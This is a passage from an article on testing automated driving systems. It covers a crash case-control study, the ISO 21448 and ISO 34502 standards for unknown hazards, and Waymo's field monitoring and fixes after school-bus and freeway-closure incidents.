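Liu and colleagues cite a figure of over 90% for crashes in ordinary conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), the source of that figure, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated features to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles.

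The 90% figure probably combines two of their results. About 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at work zones or at the scene of an earlier incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving, so at least 93% involved neither. But 11% of the crashes happened in rain, and if rain counts as unusual, the minimum falls to 82%.

Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver at the wheel. The other 1,099 involved more highly automated vehicles, and these crashes seem to have been even more ordinary. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the share of crashes at work zones or earlier incidents was 7.48% higher for driver assistance. If they mean percentage points, the share for the more automated vehicles was only about 1.4%, close to the 1.3% for human drivers. However, a human was often driving the more automated vehicles too. Of the 67 that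 hit a human-driven vehicle from behind, 72% were in manual mode.

Abdel-Aty and Ding's study cannot show which conditions are dangerous, because it compares crashes with other crashes and not with safe driving. They acknowledge this, and explain that the two groups differ too much in how far they drive. Conditions that account for a small share of crashes can still carry a high risk per mile if they are rare enough. Also, 94% of the crashes they studied caused slight injuries or none, so the conditions that lead to deaths could be quite different.

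The finding is a good reason to test routine driving thoroughly, which the school-bus recall supports, but not to spend less effort on rare emergencies. Crash forms also have few categories, so a collision caused by an odd combination of ordinary things, such as Autoware stopping at a green light, would probably count as ordinary.

### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

Two international standards from 2022 deal with this problem. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed, for example because the software misinterprets what its sensors detect. All three recalls involved hazards of this kind.

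The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios (Area 2 in a draft, ISO 2021) and estimate the remaining risk from the unknown hazardous ones (Area 3). ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the requirement as safe behavior in known scenarios and a "sufficiently low" likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

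The ISO standard leaves the exact limit to an acceptance criterion, and its example of one derived from traffic statistics is "one accident per X km". Suppose a developer decides that unknown hazardous scenarios may occur at most once per million kilometres. By the mileage formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million kilometres of driving without meeting one. If one appears, it is no longer unknown, but the developer has to change the software and, strictly speaking, restart the count.

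ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes how to build the tests. Engineers define the relevant range of scenarios, identify the factors that increase risk, and combine these into critical scenarios. They also need a representative set of tests that covers the range well enough to search for unknown hazards. One annex describes constrained random testing for this purpose, and another discusses whether the traffic data are enough to set parameter ranges. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it covers freeway construction zones but not a school bus on a city street.

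Both standards offer guidance on the search, but following them doesn't guarantee that the chosen range includes every emergency. Random testing within that range can reveal unexpected combinations, and so can the weighted traffic that Liu and colleagues use to look for unknown failures.

### What monitoring after release adds

Unlike the 2019 version, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a clause on the period after release, which requires developers to monitor vehicles in service and to evaluate and resolve any problems. Monitoring can find events that nobody had listed, and developers can use the fleet's known mileage to work out how often those events happen.

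Field monitoring worked fairly quickly in the school-bus case. Waymo released the faulty software widely in mid-September 2025, and its monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first police citation. In October, engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. It knows of 12 citations and no collisions.

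Robotaxis often encounter school buses, so a fault in handling them soon shows up. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, using different versions of the software. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred only about three times over that distance. An update could worsen the cars' response to such an event and be replaced by the next update before any car encountered one.

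The first fix may also be too narrow. After the Phoenix events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. After the Bay Area events in May, it restricted freeway driving again and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down whenever the car might be in one.

Engineers can look for missing conditions before a visible failure occurs. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts with a Bayesian network, a model in which experts enter the conditions known to cause perception errors and how likely each condition is to cause one. If the errors on the road do not fit the model, experts look for a condition that would explain the difference and add it. For example, if a camera misses pedestrians on wet roads five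 times as often as predicted, but only in the late afternoon, the missing condition may be low sun reflecting off the water.

Once testers discover a hazardous event, they can also vary its properties to find others like it, as ISO 34502 recommends. For the San Antonio flood, engineers could vary the depth of the water, the speed limit and the distance to the car behind. They might find that the vehicle stops for the same water on a road with a lower speed limit, or that it stops so abruptly on a fast road that the car behind hits it.
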